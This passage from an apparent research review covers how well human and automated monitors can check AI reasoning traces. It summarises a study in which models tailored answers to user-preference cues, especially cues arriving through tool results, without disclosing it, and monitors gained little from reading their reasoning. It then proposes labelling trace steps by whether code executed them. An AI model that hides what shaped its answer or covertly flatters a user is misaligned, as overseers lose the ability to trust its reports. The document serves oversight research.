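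Few controlled studies directly address partial guarantees. None compares free text, fully executed programs and mixed traces while counting missed errors and false alarms separately. They also provide little evidence about what happens after someone finds an error. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) is an exception in its design because it counts how often a user's feedback turned a wrong answer into a right one.

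### Influences that arrive through tools

An automated monitor can read every line of a long trace, but the trace may still leave out what influenced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether such omissions are more common when the influence comes from a tool. Their test, FACE-Eval, has 5,000 samples with a clue about the user's preferences and 100 without. One scenario asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the clue suggests whether the user is liberal or conservative.

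The clue appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, with identical wording. It is also either a direct summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them. One language model judges whether the answer takes the user's side. In a separate step, the same judge reads only the reasoning and decides whether it states an intention to tailor the answer. Gema and colleagues are most interested in answers that follow the clue without any such statement:

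unstated adoption = (share of answers that follow the clue) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the intention)

If half the answers follow the clue and 60% of those have reasoning that states the intention to follow it, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the clue without stating that intention in the reasoning.

In all 15 open-weight models, which ranged from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, the intention to adopt a clue appeared in the reasoning less often when the clue came from a tool. Adoption without a stated intention was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for these clues, depending on the model. It was also more common with raw material than with summaries in 28 of 30 comparisons.

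Gema and colleagues then had GPT-5.6-Luna monitor the largest model from each of the eight families. They scored the monitor by the chance that it rates a transcript whose answer followed the clue as more suspicious than one whose answer didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the full transcript, the monitor scored between 0.71 and 0.73 in all four conditions, so the source of the clue made little difference to overall detection. Adding the reasoning to the context and answer raised the score by 0.010 to 0.019 when the clue was in the user's message, but when the clue came from a tool, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

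A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, benefited from the reasoning in every condition, so the result depends on the monitor. Both monitors did worse on model-condition combinations with more unstated adoption (correlations of −0.54 for GPT-5.6-Luna and −0.78 for GPT-4o-mini), though some other difference among the models could have caused this.

This evidence applies only indirectly to code. Gema and colleagues wrote the tool call themselves before the model took over, and the tool returned information about a person rather than the result of a calculation. A calculated result such as 4800 doesn't reveal what the user would like to hear. But agents often receive emails, documents and program outputs through tools too, and a complete record of what a tool returned doesn't make the model report how it used the material.

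Asking for better reporting didn't reliably help. Instructing models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and say how it had affected the answer narrowed the gap between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often adopted clues in user messages without saying so, which doesn't help a monitor. Telling the models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either, and changed it by at most 7 points.

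An overseer who can't see the full reasoning has even less evidence to check. In a keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged a planted hint in their reasoning text in about 87.5% of cases, but in their answers to the user in only about 28.6%. Chen and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, OpenAI and Google showed only summaries of their models' reasoning, even to developers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's free-form reasoning is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

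### Labelling steps as executed, simulated or free

A system could at least show overseers which steps have a guarantee. No published system seems to label every step as executed, simulated or free, although several use other kinds of labels. Zhou and colleagues tag facts, formulas and calculations before rendering them in each format. ReasonDiag labels sentences by their purpose, such as planning, computing or self-checking, and by whether they contain a checkable claim. The function names in Leng and colleagues' traces identify the type of each step. None of these labels shows whether an interpreter ran a step.

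Many designs already track which steps were executed as code. Chain of Code has to track which lines Python ran, because it sends the others to the model. An agent's software records each program and its output, and everything else in the trace is free text. The labels should come from these records, because the FACE-Eval results suggest that models' reports of their sources are unreliable.

The three labels wouldn't be enough by themselves. In the contract program, Python executes `clause_applies = True`, so a simple system would mark that line as executed, even though it needs human judgement more than any other line. A better label would trace each value to its source. The penalty of €4,800 would then carry a note that an interpreter computed it from five values the model chose or copied, and the system could list those values.

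It could also rerun the program with each of those values changed, to show the overseer which ones matter most. For the invented contract, such a list might include:

| Value the model supplied | Changed to | New penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The clause applies | The clause doesn't apply | €0 |
| 12 days late | 13 days late | €5,200 |
| 0.5% per day | 0.6% per day | €5,760 |
| Cap of 10% | Cap of 9% | €4,800 |

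The overseer with ten minutes would start with the first row and could leave the cap until last. This partly answers the objection that the free steps decide the result, because the executed steps help the overseer find which free step decides it. The method works only where a program uses the value, so it couldn't rank the sentences in the paragraph about the strike. It would also miss anything the model left out. If the contract allowed five days' grace and the model overlooked it, there would be no value to change or step to label.

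Labels might mislead people in the way that highlights did. If most lines of a trace are labeled "executed", an overseer may feel that most of the checking is done. A trial could test this by showing people the same mixed traces with and without labels. Half the answers would be wrong, with errors only in steps that no interpreter can check. Researchers would need to report separately how many wrong answers people accepted and how many right ones they rejected.
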